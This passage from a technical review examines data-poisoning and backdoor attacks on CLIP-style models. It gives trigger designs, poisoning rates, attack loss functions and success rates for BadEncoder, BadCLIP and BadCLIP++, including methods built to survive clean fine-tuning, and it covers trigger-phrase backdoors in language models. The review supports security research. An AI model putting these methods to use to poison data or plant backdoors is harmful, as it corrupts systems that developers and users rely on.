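The backdoor trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard in the upper left corner of 224-by-224-pixel images. The team pasted it onto varied training images and gave them captions containing the target label. Each model could hold only one backdoor, so the team trained 32 models at each of three poisoning levels, between 150 and 1,500 pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate was about 50%. Neither kind of attack caused a statistically significant loss of clean accuracy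 in any poisoned model.

The backdoor took a hundred times as many pairs as the targeted attack for a similar success rate, probably in part because memorising one picture is easier than learning a trigger that works on any picture. The backdoor attacker also knew less, since Carlini and Terzis let the targeted attacker use the published ImageNet prompts as captions but limited the backdoor attacker to captions already in the dataset.

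Even 300 poisoned pairs are spread thinly. At a rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains 0.1 poisoned pairs on average, so about nine batches in ten contain none and most of the rest contain only one. Over the whole run, the model was trained on 90 million pairs, counting repeats, of which 9,000 were poisoned. That was enough for it to associate a small checkerboard with a class about half the time.

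### Patch size, position and model size

Training 32 models for every variation would have cost too much, so Carlini and Terzis switched to a measure that varies less from model to model. Their backdoor z-score is based on how similar two unrelated images become when both carry the trigger. Write $f(u)$ for the embedding of image $u$, and $u\oplus b$ for the same image with trigger $b$ pasted on. Then

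$$
z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[f(u\oplus b)\cdot f(v\oplus b)\big]-\operatorname{mean}\big[f(u)\cdot f(v)\big]}{\operatorname{sd}\big[f(u)\cdot f(v)\big]}
$$

where the means and the standard deviation run over pairs of images $u$ and $v$. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, but its results only make sense with the standard deviation.) In a model with 300 poisoned pairs, two ordinary images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, and two triggered images had one of 0.78, five standard deviations higher. The z-score needed only eight models per setting.

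Carlini and Terzis justify the measure by showing that the chance of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with their similarity. It is still only a proxy for the attack success rate, because it shows that triggered images cluster together but not that they are near the target class. A score of five corresponded to a success rate of only about 50%, so a high score doesn't mean that the attack nearly always works.

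With 75 poisoned pairs, a trigger of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, but one of 4 by 4, which covers 16 of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels, worked to some extent. The score rose with trigger size up to 16 by 16, then levelled off and may have fallen at 32 by 32, so an attacker gains little from a larger, more conspicuous trigger.

The effect of the patch's position unexpectedly depended on the number of poisoned pairs. The team compared placing the patch always in the upper left corner with placing it at random, at five poisoning levels. With 75 pairs, the fixed corner gave a z-score of 2.5 and random placement gave nearly zero, as expected if a pattern that always appears in the same place is easier to learn. Above about 300 pairs the order reversed, because adding pairs with the patch in the corner helped only a little while random placement became much more effective. Random placement also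 produced a backdoor that worked wherever the patch appeared, which matters in practice because a sticker on a real object will rarely be in the upper left corner of a photograph.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. One with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and models with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The trend suggests that today's much larger encoders don't resist poisoning better, but Carlini and Terzis only had the resources to test their standard model and smaller ones, all far smaller than today's encoders.

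### When the linear probe escapes

Carlini and Terzis also tested whether poisoning carried over to a linear probe, which they trained on the embeddings of 50,000 clean ImageNet images. In targeted poisoning, the probe mislabelled the chosen image if and only if the zero-shot classifier did. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while a probe on the same image encoder was not, and they did not explain why.

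The trigger may affect the zero-shot classifier more than the probe because the zero-shot classifier's weights come from text embeddings, while the probe's are learned from image embeddings. CLIP typically places the two kinds of embedding in separate regions of the shared space. In a simplified example, only two entries of the embedding matter for bananas. Real banana photographs have about 0.4 in the first entry and 0 in the second, other photographs have 0 in both, and the banana prompt has 0.4 in both. Poisoning moves triggered pictures to 0 in the first entry and 0.6 in the second. Their dot product with the prompt is then 0.24, against 0.16 for real bananas, so the zero-shot classifier labels them as bananas. The probe was trained only on images with 0 in the second entry, which gives no reason to put any weight there, so the trigger adds nothing to its banana score.

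This account also fits the high z-scores, since triggered images could cluster tightly in a region of the embedding space that the probe doesn't associate with the target. It doesn't explain why targeted poisoning always fooled both classifiers, and the study didn't test this account. A zero-shot attack success rate is a poor guide to how well an attack works on systems that keep only the image encoder.

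### The 2025 replication

Huang, Erfani and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment in 2025 to obtain poisoned models for testing an outlier detector. They tried several kinds of trigger on two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. With a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack success rate on ResNet-50 reached 100%, twice the 2021 figure for the same poisoning rate. On ViT-B/16, some triggers had much lower success rates.

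A larger number of poisoned pairs can't explain the higher figure. Many of the dataset's web addresses had stopped working, and the team could download only 2.3 million of the pairs, according to its code notes, reproduced in the software index Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*. Poisoning 0.01% of those gives about 230 poisoned pairs, fewer than the 300 in 2021.

Patch position is a better candidate. The code saves the trigger's location separately for each poisoned image, which suggests that the location varied, whereas the 50% figure comes from a patch fixed in one corner. But in the 2021 experiments random placement did better than the fixed corner only from about 300 pairs, so it shouldn't have helped much with 230. The captions could matter too. Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the dataset, including some that fit the label badly, and captions closer to the test prompts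 would make the attack stronger. The optimiser, batch size and learning rate may also have differed.

Averaging may explain part of the difference between the two success rates. The 2021 figure is a mean over 32 models, and a mean of 50% could come from 32 backdoors that each succeed half the time, or from 16 that always succeed and 16 that always fail. With outcomes that uneven, a team training one model per setting could easily get 100%. The steady z-scores of the larger models make such a split less likely, though they don't exclude it. Explaining the difference would require starting from the 2021 set-up and changing one thing at a time. Until then, "0.01% is enough" is a fair summary of both studies for a ResNet-50 trained on a few million pairs, but neither success rate necessarily applies to other set-ups.

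The weaker results on ViT-B/16 deserve more attention because nearly all the leading encoders are now Vision Transformers. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) divides triggers into visible ones, such as a pasted patch, and invisible ones, such as WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. A ResNet applies the same small filters across the image, so it can detect a local pattern wherever it appears. ViT-B/16 works on fixed squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a randomly placed trigger patch usually falls across several of them in a different way each time. Vision Transformers also tend to need more data than convolutional networks, and 2.3 million pairs is very little. The protection would disappear with enough training data if the small dataset explains the weak backdoors, but some of it might remain if the architecture is the cause.

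### One model trained on LAION-400M

Only one experiment comes close to the size of the original CLIP's training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) poisoned LAION-400M, a public list of about 408 million image URLs with captions. They assumed an attacker who buys expired domains and can replace the images hosted there, but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. They made the replacements only in their own copy of the data.

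The first of their two goals was to make the model label a chosen picture as an unrelated class. They chose ten ImageNet classes whose names each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images on domains for sale. For "apple", they took 1,000 captions containing the word and replaced all 1,000 images with the same unrelated picture, so that the model would label that picture as an apple.

The second goal was to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify harmless images as unsafe. The team chose ten harmless images and used each to replace 1,000 images whose captions were marked unsafe in the dataset's index. An attacker could use this method to get someone else's picture blocked.

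All twenty attacks were carried out in the same model to save money. The model, a ViT-B/32 (a Vision Transformer that splits images into 32-pixel squares), was trained for 32 passes through the data in batches of 3,072 on 16 graphics processors. The attacks succeeded for six of the ten label targets and nine of the ten "unsafe" targets.

The attack on each target used 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. All twenty attacks together used 20,000 pairs, or about 0.005%. An appendix to the paper gives the share per target as 0.000025%, but this has an extra zero and would mean only about 100 images.

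The attacker in this experiment couldn't write any of the captions. Earlier reasoning suggested that varied captions push the change into the image encoder, and these were very varied, with a thousand captions written by a thousand different people. Some of the "apple" captions were presumably about phones rather than fruit, but the attack still worked in six cases out of ten.

The two success rates are hard to compare. In a label attack, the target label has to score higher than 999 other classes, while an "unsafe" attack only has to bring the image within a set distance of any one of the filter's unwanted concepts. The "unsafe" test also used a filter built on the poisoned encoder, so it doesn't show that anyone can affect the copies of the filter already in use, which rely on an encoder trained earlier.

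### Whether the number or the share matters

A developer would like to know whether a larger dataset is safer. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs rather than a fixed share, additional clean data give no protection, and they also give the attacker more places to put the poison. The main results on CLIP look like this when set side by side:

| Attack | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per target | Poisoning rate | Times the model saw them | Success rate |
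|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 90 | 40% |
| Targeted, YFCC | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 450 | 20% |
| Targeted, LAION-400M, label | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 32,000 | 60% |
| Targeted, LAION-400M, "unsafe" | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 32,000 | 90% |
| Backdoor, Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 9,000 | about 50% |

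The table doesn't show that dataset size is irrelevant, although people often cite the LAION-400M run as proof. The poisoning rates for the three label attacks are within a factor of 2.5 of each other, while the numbers of poisoned pairs differ by a factor of more than 300. To match three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, an attacker would need about 400 in LAION-400M if only the share mattered, or three if only the number mattered. The LAION-400M run used 1,000, which is more than enough in either case, so its success doesn't show which one matters.

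Carlini and Terzis tested this more directly by shrinking their dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor's z-score stayed about the same from 50,000 training pairs to 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the z-score was steady up to a million training pairs but dropped at two and three million. They conclude that once the number of poisoned pairs passes a threshold, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

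The same data allow a less alarming reading, in which the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs. Clean data did dilute the attack when there were only 75 poisoned pairs, which were enough in a dataset of one million but not in one of two million. If the share is what matters, 300 poisoned pairs should start to fail somewhere between four and eight million, but the experiment stopped at three million. It shows that a backdoor can survive a sixtyfold fall in the poisoning rate if the attack starts with more poisoned pairs than it needs, but not that 300 would be enough for a dataset of any size.

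The poisoned share of the data can't fully determine an attack's success either. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which studies attacks on CLIP through poisoned captions, kept the poisoning rate constant while enlarging the dataset. Success rose quickly with the number of poisoned pairs and then levelled off, whereas it would have stayed flat if only the share mattered. However, models trained on more data also train for more steps and learn everything better, including the poison, which weakens this evidence. The kind of data also mattered. In a sample of a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned captions were enough for triggers in search queries to bring up the attacker's chosen images most of the time. In an equally large sample from YFCC, a trigger sentence needed about 250. The paper attributes this to the noisier captions in YFCC, which could also help to explain the lower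 success of targeted poisoning on that dataset in 2021.

### The comparison with language models

The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the training data in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and a successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

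The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared at a similar point in training across the models, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

In this design the larger datasets went with larger models, which learn from fewer examples, so the increase in model size could have offset the effect of adding clean data. Souly and colleagues partly checked this by training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and got similar results. They also fine-tuned a trained model on poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, and again the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples.

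Later work on fine-tuning also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but that the choice of examples matters too. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs that planted a backdoor in a language model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 would have been almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which is a narrow range for testing dilution. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) changed only which poisoned examples were used, keeping their number, the model, the trigger and the clean data fixed, and success ranged from 3% to 80%. An attacker who chooses examples carefully may therefore need fewer than a threshold measured with randomly chosen examples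 suggests. The effects of patch position in CLIP are a small example of this dependence on which poisoned examples are used.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to CLIP. Each poisoned document in the experiments of Souly and colleagues contains several hundred gibberish tokens, and the model is trained to predict each of them. A poisoned image-caption pair provides only one comparison per pass through the data, and its effect depends on the other pairs in the batch. However, CLIP training repeats each pair about 30 times.

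The language-model study's finding about batches may carry over better. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on how many training steps include some poison, though they present this as a guess that needs further work.

If someone had placed 300 poisoned pairs among the original CLIP model's 400 million, the poisoning rate would have been 133 times lower than in the 2021 backdoor experiment. But OpenAI used batches 32 times as large, so a poisoned pair would still have appeared in about one batch in 41, compared with one in ten. Most of the dilution would have been within the batch, where each pair contributes 1/32,768 of the loss instead of 1/1,024. If the number of poisoned steps matters most, larger datasets protect a model much less than their size suggests, because developers tend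 to enlarge the batches too. If a pair's weight within the step also matters, the protection is real. No one has separated the two effects in CLIP training, but an experiment could try to do so with fairly little compute by training on the same poisoned dataset with several batch sizes.

The evidence on CLIP so far indicates that both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data matter. When the share is held constant, attack success rises with the number. Adding clean data also weakens the attack, at least when there are few poisoned examples. The language-model results make it plausible that this dilution is weak at large scale, and anyone planning a defence should probably assume so, although it remains an assumption for CLIP.

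### Small models and few targets

Most of the models in this research are trained on only a few million image-text pairs and classify poorly. They typically reach 15% to 20% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the best original CLIP model. Limited computing power keeps the training sets small. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* gives this as its reason for using 3 million pairs, and adds that many recent studies use similar amounts. *ToxicTextCLIP* trained its models on a million pairs each, and the one trained on YFCC had a clean accuracy of 11% before any attack.

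It's unclear whether this makes poisoning look more or less effective than it is. A weak model favors the right class only slightly, so a trigger or a few false captions may have less to overcome than in a model that classifies confidently. But the larger and more accurate models in the 2021 experiments were easier to backdoor, perhaps because models that are better at learning rare patterns from captions also learn the attacker's pattern better. The weaker backdoors on ViT-B/16 could be another sign that undertrained models are harder to backdoor.

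The LAION-400M run avoids the problem of scale, but it produced only one model, with ten targets for each goal. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and nine out of ten with a rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. These ranges assume that the ten attempts were independent, but all of them shared one training run, and the poisoning pulled all ten "unsafe" images towards the same kind of caption. A second run with a different random seed could give noticeably different results.

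The run also tested only one number of poisoned pairs, so it can't show how few would have been enough, and it included no backdoor. The experiments that trained CLIP models with a visual trigger used a few million pairs at most, so the claim that a few hundred triggered pictures could backdoor a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs combines results from separate experiments. The claim may well be true, but testing it would take a run the size of the LAION-400M one with the trigger included, and preferably several.

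## Implanting backdoors in models that are already trained

Large training runs are expensive, so most researchers who want to backdoor an accurate model start from a public checkpoint, usually one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. They either fine-tune it on poisoned pairs or change its weights using their own training objective.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of this attack in *CleanCLIP*, a paper mainly about repairing poisoned models. They first trained CLIP models from scratch on the 3 million image-caption pairs of Conceptual Captions, but these models reached a clean accuracy of only about 19% on ImageNet. For a more realistic test, they used OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, which was trained on 400 million pairs and scored 59.6%. They took 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, pasted a small patch onto 1,500 of the images, and gave those images captions such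 as "a photo of a banana". They then fine-tuned the model on all 500,000 pairs for five passes. The fine-tuned model labelled 94.6% of triggered images as bananas, while its clean accuracy fell only to 58.4%.

Backdoors can therefore also take hold in models that classify well, which the small models trained from scratch had left in doubt. The attack also took little training. Five passes over 500,000 pairs amount to 2.5 million training examples, about one five-thousandth of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original run.

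### Poisoned data and control of training

An experiment like this can represent two different situations. In one, a company downloads a clean checkpoint and fine-tunes it on captioned product photographs from the web. An attacker who got poisoned pairs into that collection controls only some of the data. The company chooses the loss, the learning rate and the number of passes, and the attacker can't check the fine-tuned model before the company starts using it.

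An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has far more freedom and can choose all of those settings, invent a new loss, try many runs and release the model with the best-hidden backdoor. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) describe two such publishers: a provider who backdoors its own encoder, and a third party who alters someone else's clean encoder and republishes it, for example on GitHub. They point out that neither can harm a developer who takes encoders only from trusted sources.

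Bansal and colleagues present their experiment as an attack by someone who alters OpenAI's checkpoint and republishes it. But they used CLIP's ordinary loss, so a company that fine-tuned in the same way on the same 1,500 poisoned pairs would presumably end up with the same backdoor. An attack that needs a special loss can't work through poisoned data alone, because no company would train its own model with the attacker's loss.

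### Rewriting the image encoder

BadEncoder needs a special loss and uses no captions at all. The attacker starts with a clean image encoder, a trigger, a set of unlabelled images and at least one reference picture of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck. Write $f$ for the clean encoder, $f'$ for the altered copy, $x$ for an unlabelled image, $r$ for the reference picture and $x\oplus b$ for an image with the trigger. With one reference picture, training minimises

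$$
-\operatorname{mean}_x\big[\cos(f'(x\oplus b),f'(r))\big]-\lambda_1\cos(f'(r),f(r))-\lambda_2\operatorname{mean}_x\big[\cos(f'(x),f(x))\big]
$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term moves every triggered image to the embedding of the truck. The second keeps the truck where the clean encoder had put it, since otherwise training could satisfy the first term by moving the truck somewhere meaningless. The third keeps ordinary images in place, which preserves clean accuracy.

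The backdoored image encoder still matches CLIP's text encoder, which the attacker leaves unchanged. The embedding of a truck photograph is already close to that of the prompt "a photo of a truck", so triggered images that the encoder maps to the photograph's embedding will usually get the truck label too.

Jia and colleagues tested the role of each term on a small encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The full attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images. Removing the second term lowered the rate to 59%. Removing the third lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 50%, and the less accurate classifier no longer recognised the reference truck, so the attack succeeded only 9% of the time. The choice of reference picture mattered as much. Two other photographs of trucks gave success rates of 12% and 0.2% because the classifier misclassified them, but using all three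 together brought the rate back to 99%.

To attack CLIP, Jia and colleagues altered OpenAI's released image encoder over 200 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. On STL-10, a benchmark with ten classes of animals and vehicles, zero-shot accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%, and the trigger worked 99.96% of the time. On German traffic signs, accuracy stayed at 29.8% and the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. The trigger worked 100% of the time on photographs of house numbers, but this is less impressive because the clean model was hardly better than guessing on that task and already gave the target digit to 54% of the triggered images.

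Someone who can only put captioned pictures on the web cannot carry out the BadEncoder attack, because a caption cannot make the training program keep an image's embedding close to the one an earlier model gave it. BadEncoder is therefore evidence about the risk of untrusted checkpoints, not untrusted data.

### Fitting the trigger to the model

When the trigger is an arbitrary patch, fine-tuning has to move the embeddings of triggered images from their original positions to the target class. Liang and colleagues shortened that distance in their 2024 attack, BadCLIP, by adapting the trigger to the model before any poisoning. They froze OpenAI's ResNet-50 model and used 1,900 banana image-text pairs and 10,000 other pairs to adjust the pixels of a 16-by-16 patch until images carrying it had embeddings closer to the banana class.

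Their objective has a text part and an image part. The text part is the row half of CLIP's loss, with banana captions as the correct match for triggered images. For a picture $x$ of something else and a real banana photograph $y$, the image part is roughly

$$
\max\big(0,\;d(f(x\oplus b),f(y))-d(f(x\oplus b),f(x))+\eta\big)
$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $\eta$ is a margin. It reaches zero once the triggered picture is closer to the banana than to its own original by at least the margin.

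The team then fine-tuned the checkpoint for ten passes through 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of which were poisoned. They took the false captions from real banana pairs. A third of the poisoned images were ones that the clean model ranked second-closest to bananas, a third were as unlike bananas as possible, and the rest were random.

Liang and colleagues expected that the weights would need to change only slightly, making the tampering harder to detect. They also expected that later training on clean banana pictures would do little to separate them from pictures containing the trigger, because the model would represent the two similarly.

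The optimised trigger worked 98.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 58.6%. A plain patch worked 96.3% of the time. Fine-tuning both models on 100,000 clean pairs reduced the success rate to 92.5% for the optimised trigger and 64.5% for the plain patch. Fine-tuning also lowered every model's accuracy, including that of an unpoisoned model, which dropped to 55.4%.

A trigger optimised against a model might fool it without any poisoning, which would make the trigger an adversarial patch rather than a backdoor. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced BadCLIP on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and tested it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Triggered images got the target label 9.9% of the time with clean encoders, about what chance would give, and 99.9% of the time with poisoned ones. In that reproduction, at least, nearly all of the effect came from the poisoned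 training.

Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training and starts from a clean pre-trained model for efficiency. They say the attack would also work if victims downloaded a poisoned dataset and trained on it themselves. This claim is reasonable if the victim fine-tunes a public checkpoint, because the attacker can fit the trigger to a copy of it. If the victim trains a new model from random weights, the attacker has to fit the trigger to some existing model and hope it also works on the new one.

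### A backdoor in the prompts

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) published a different attack, also named *BadCLIP*, at about the same time, so a citation of "BadCLIP" can mean either paper. Their attack leaves both of CLIP's encoders as OpenAI released them and targets prompt learning, in which a developer replaces hand-written wording such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images. The attacker is a company that offers prompt learning as a service.

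BadEncoder needs a lot of data, and the team wanted an attack that works with little. In their test on STL-10, BadEncoder succeeded 99.96% of the time with 50,000 extra images from that dataset, 92% with 5,000 and 17% with 1,000. With 5,000 images of house numbers, it succeeded 11% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

Their own method trains a small network that takes the embedding of an image and produces four vectors, which go in front of every class name. The prompts therefore differ from image to image, and a trigger in the image can alter the prompts as well as the image embedding. Write $\theta$ for the weights of this network and $\delta$ for the trigger, a faint pattern of noise that covers the whole image. The attacker trains both together by minimising

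$$
\operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{target}\mid x+\delta)\big]+\operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{true class}\mid x)\big]
$$

while keeping every pixel change within a small limit. Here $p_\theta$ is CLIP's usual softmax probability, computed with the generated prompts.

Bai and colleagues used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 16 labelled images per class, with no image-caption pairs. Averaged over 11 datasets, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time on the classes in the training data and 99.0% on other classes from the same datasets. On clean images from the training classes, the poisoned prompts were 79.6% accurate, compared with 69.3% for hand-written prompts and 80.5% for a method of the same type without a backdoor, so a customer would see the improvement they expected. On the other classes, the poisoned prompts scored 69.9%, below the 74.2% of the hand-written ones.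 The method without a backdoor also scored below the hand-written prompts there, but by a smaller margin.

The trigger needed prompts that change with each image to work reliably on classes not used in training. When the team learned one fixed set of vectors for all images, the trigger still worked 95.3% of the time on the training classes but only 2.2% on the others.

This attack leaves the encoders unaltered, so fine-tuning them on clean data is not the obvious remedy. Bai and colleagues tried pruning sensitive neurons, but this removed the backdoor only at settings that badly reduced clean accuracy. A customer could simply discard the purchased prompts and go back to hand-written ones. Because the attack does not change the encoders, it provides no evidence about whether poisoned web data can corrupt them.

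### Built to survive clean training

BadCLIP++, which Liang and colleagues published in 2026, keeps the set-up of their 2024 attack: the same ResNet-50 checkpoint, 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions and 1,500 poisoned pairs about bananas. It changes how the attacker makes the poisoned pairs and, optionally, how the attacker trains on them.

The trigger now looks like a small QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging, and its position varies from picture to picture. The attacker also inserts a banana phrase at a random point in the original caption instead of replacing it, so the text still partly fits the picture. This hides the poison better but weakens it, because the original words dilute the banana meaning. Making this one change to the 2024 attack cut its success rate from 98.8% to 63.2%.

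Liang and colleagues brought the success rate back to 98.9% with two changes. They optimised the trigger to produce the tight cluster near real banana photographs that their theory of persistence requires. They also searched for the 1,500 pairs whose mixed captions have an average embedding as close as possible to that of ordinary banana captions.

An attacker who controls training can then add two terms to CLIP's loss:

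$$
\mathcal{L}+\alpha\operatorname{mean}_{i}\big[1-\cos(v_i,t_i)\big]+\beta\sum_n F_n(\theta_n-\theta_n^{0})^2
$$

The mean covers only the poisoned pairs, and the term pulls each poisoned image directly towards its caption. In the last term, $\theta_n$ is a weight of the model, $\theta_n^{0}$ is its value in the original checkpoint, and $F_n$ estimates how much ordinary performance depends on that weight. This term discourages changes that would damage ordinary performance. With both terms, the trigger worked 99.99% of the time both before and after fine-tuning on clean pairs.

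The table compares the attacks on the ResNet-50 checkpoint, using measurements from the 2024 and 2026 papers by Liang and colleagues. The unaltered checkpoint has a clean accuracy of 59.7%.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Success rate after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | data | 58.7% | 96.3% | 64.5% |
| BadEncoder | training | 58.6% | 89.0% | 53.2% |
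| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | data | 58.6% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| BadCLIP++ without the extra loss terms | data | 58.8% | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| BadCLIP++ in full | data and training | 58.9% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The nearly perfect persistence in the last row requires the attacker to control training. An attacker who can only supply data is limited to the results in the row above, which are hardly better than those of the 2024 attack. That attacker mainly gains captions that attract less suspicion. The data-only version is also more vulnerable to the repair procedure from *CleanCLIP*, which cut its success rate to 81.1%, compared with 89.6% for the 2024 attack.

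BadCLIP++ had a larger advantage over other attacks with physical triggers than with edited image files. In a physical test, where printing, camera angle and partly hidden patterns interfere with the trigger, it worked 65.0% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the plain patch. The 2024 attack failed completely, although it had worked 98.8% of the time on edited image files.

### Why these are not tests of web-scale training

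In all of these experiments on released CLIP models, OpenAI had finished pre-training, on data it never released, before the attack began. Researchers still often describe these as attacks on pre-training. Jia and colleagues divide the work into two stages, pre-training an encoder and building a classifier on it, and place BadEncoder in the first. Liang and colleagues describe an attacker who can access the pre-training data or directly control pre-training. The label makes sense to someone who downloads an encoder, because for them everything before the download is pre-training. The poisoned data also has the same form as CLIP's original data, and several of the attacks use the same loss.

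The 1,500 poisoned pairs are 0.3% of a fine-tuning set of 500,000. To reach the same share of CLIP's original 400 million pairs, an attacker would need 1.2 million. Liang and colleagues used batches of 128, so about a third of training steps included a poisoned pair, and each pair contributed 1/128 of the loss. If the 1,500 pairs had been in CLIP's original data, about one step in nine would have included one, and it would have contributed only 1/32,768 of the loss. A success rate of 95% or 99% after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that 1,500 pairs would be enough to poison a web-scale dataset.

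The high share of poisoned pairs may not have been necessary, though. When Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch on 3 million pairs, only 75 poisoned pairs, or 0.0025%, gave a success rate of 95.3%. Carlini and Terzis found a much weaker effect with the same number. Bansal and colleagues used smaller batches, twice as many passes and captions worded like the test prompts, any of which could have strengthened the attack. The result still comes from a small and inaccurate model.

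These experiments also add the poisoned pairs last, after the model has learned what bananas look like, and the attacker can stop training as soon as the backdoor works. When a model is trained from scratch, the poisoned pairs are instead scattered among clean ones from the beginning, and the model has to learn the trigger and the target class together.

Altered checkpoints may sometimes make poisoning look less serious than it is, because clean training may remove a backdoor from them more easily than one learned during pre-training. Bansal and colleagues trained models from scratch on poisoned data, then fine-tuned them on 100,000 clean pairs with CLIP's ordinary loss. The success rate of a plain patch fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%. In OpenAI's checkpoint, as the table shows, the same number of clean pairs cut it from 96.3% to 64.5%. The models trained from scratch were trained on the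 poisoned data 64 times rather than ten, at a starting learning rate 500 times higher, which may have established the backdoor more deeply. The details of the clean fine-tuning may also have differed.

It is also unclear whether an optimised trigger would carry over to a new model. Liang and colleagues made poisoned pairs with the ResNet-50 checkpoint and used them to poison four other models, without the extra loss terms. When they trained linear probes on the poisoned models, the trigger worked 77% to 99% of the time. This shows that the attacker doesn't need a copy of the victim's exact model, but those four models had also finished pre-training before they were poisoned.

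The results agree partly because the experiments are so similar. Apart from BadEncoder and the attack on prompts, the main experiments all use the same checkpoint, the same source of pairs, 1,500 poisons and bananas as the target. The 2026 paper's figures for the plain patch and the older BadCLIP after clean fine-tuning also match the 2024 paper's to the second decimal, so it presumably reuses those measurements. It is well established that a few passes over poisoned data can backdoor OpenAI's ResNet-50, but less certain how the result changes with a larger encoder, another target or a much smaller share of poison. Researchers could test all of these without training a model from scratch.

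## Poisoned captions, and tests of which encoder carries the backdoor

Most of the attacks described so far put the trigger in an image. But every training pair also includes a caption, and people search with CLIP-style models by typing queries, so an attacker may also want to control how a model responds to text. It matters which encoder learns the false association from poisoned captions, because some systems keep only one of the two. Many chatbots keep the image encoder, while Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

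### Searches for sheep that return aeroplanes

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) present three attacks on image search in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. The first pairs captions about one class, such as sheep, with a single picture from another class, such as an aeroplane, so that this picture comes up in searches for sheep. The second pairs sheep captions with many aeroplane pictures, so that searches for sheep also return aeroplanes the model never saw in training. The third does this for two pairs of classes at once. None of the attacks needs a trigger, because they work on any ordinary query about sheep.

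The team fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model for ten passes on two collections of captioned photographs. Flickr-PASCAL had about 160,000 training pairs, and 125 poisoned pairs (0.08%) linked sheep to aeroplanes. COCO had about 600,000 training pairs, and 1,420 poisoned pairs (0.24%) linked boats to dogs.

With the first attack, the chosen picture appeared among the first ten results for 96.8% of sheep queries on Flickr-PASCAL and 78.4% of boat queries on COCO. It appeared there for less than 4% of randomly chosen queries. With the second attack, 93.6% of sheep queries returned an aeroplane in the first ten results, compared with 20% of random queries. On COCO, 51.6% of boat queries returned a dog in the first ten, but only 1.2% returned one in first place. With the third attack, the top-ten rate ranged from 51.6% to 97.6%, depending on the classes. Ordinary searches worked about as well as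 before.

The second attack worked for most pairs of PASCAL's 20 classes, but it was much weaker when the attacker wanted searches to return people. Yang and colleagues point out that people appear in many pictures labelled as other classes, such as chairs or television screens. The correct captions of those pictures dilute the poisoned ones.

They also trained on a half and a quarter of COCO at the same poisoning rate, and the attack worked about equally well on all three sizes. This suggests that the proportion of poisoned pairs mattered more than their number, which fell fourfold. *ToxicTextCLIP* found the opposite when it varied the size of its dataset, but it trained models from scratch, so the two results may not conflict.

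To find out which encoder can learn the false link, the team repeated the second attack with one encoder frozen. The table gives averages over five runs on Flickr-PASCAL.

| Encoders that training could change | Aeroplane in first place | Aeroplane in first ten | Average rank of the best-placed aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.8% | 95.8% | 2.4 |
| Image only | 13.0% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| Text only | 25.1% | 88.3% | 3.8 |
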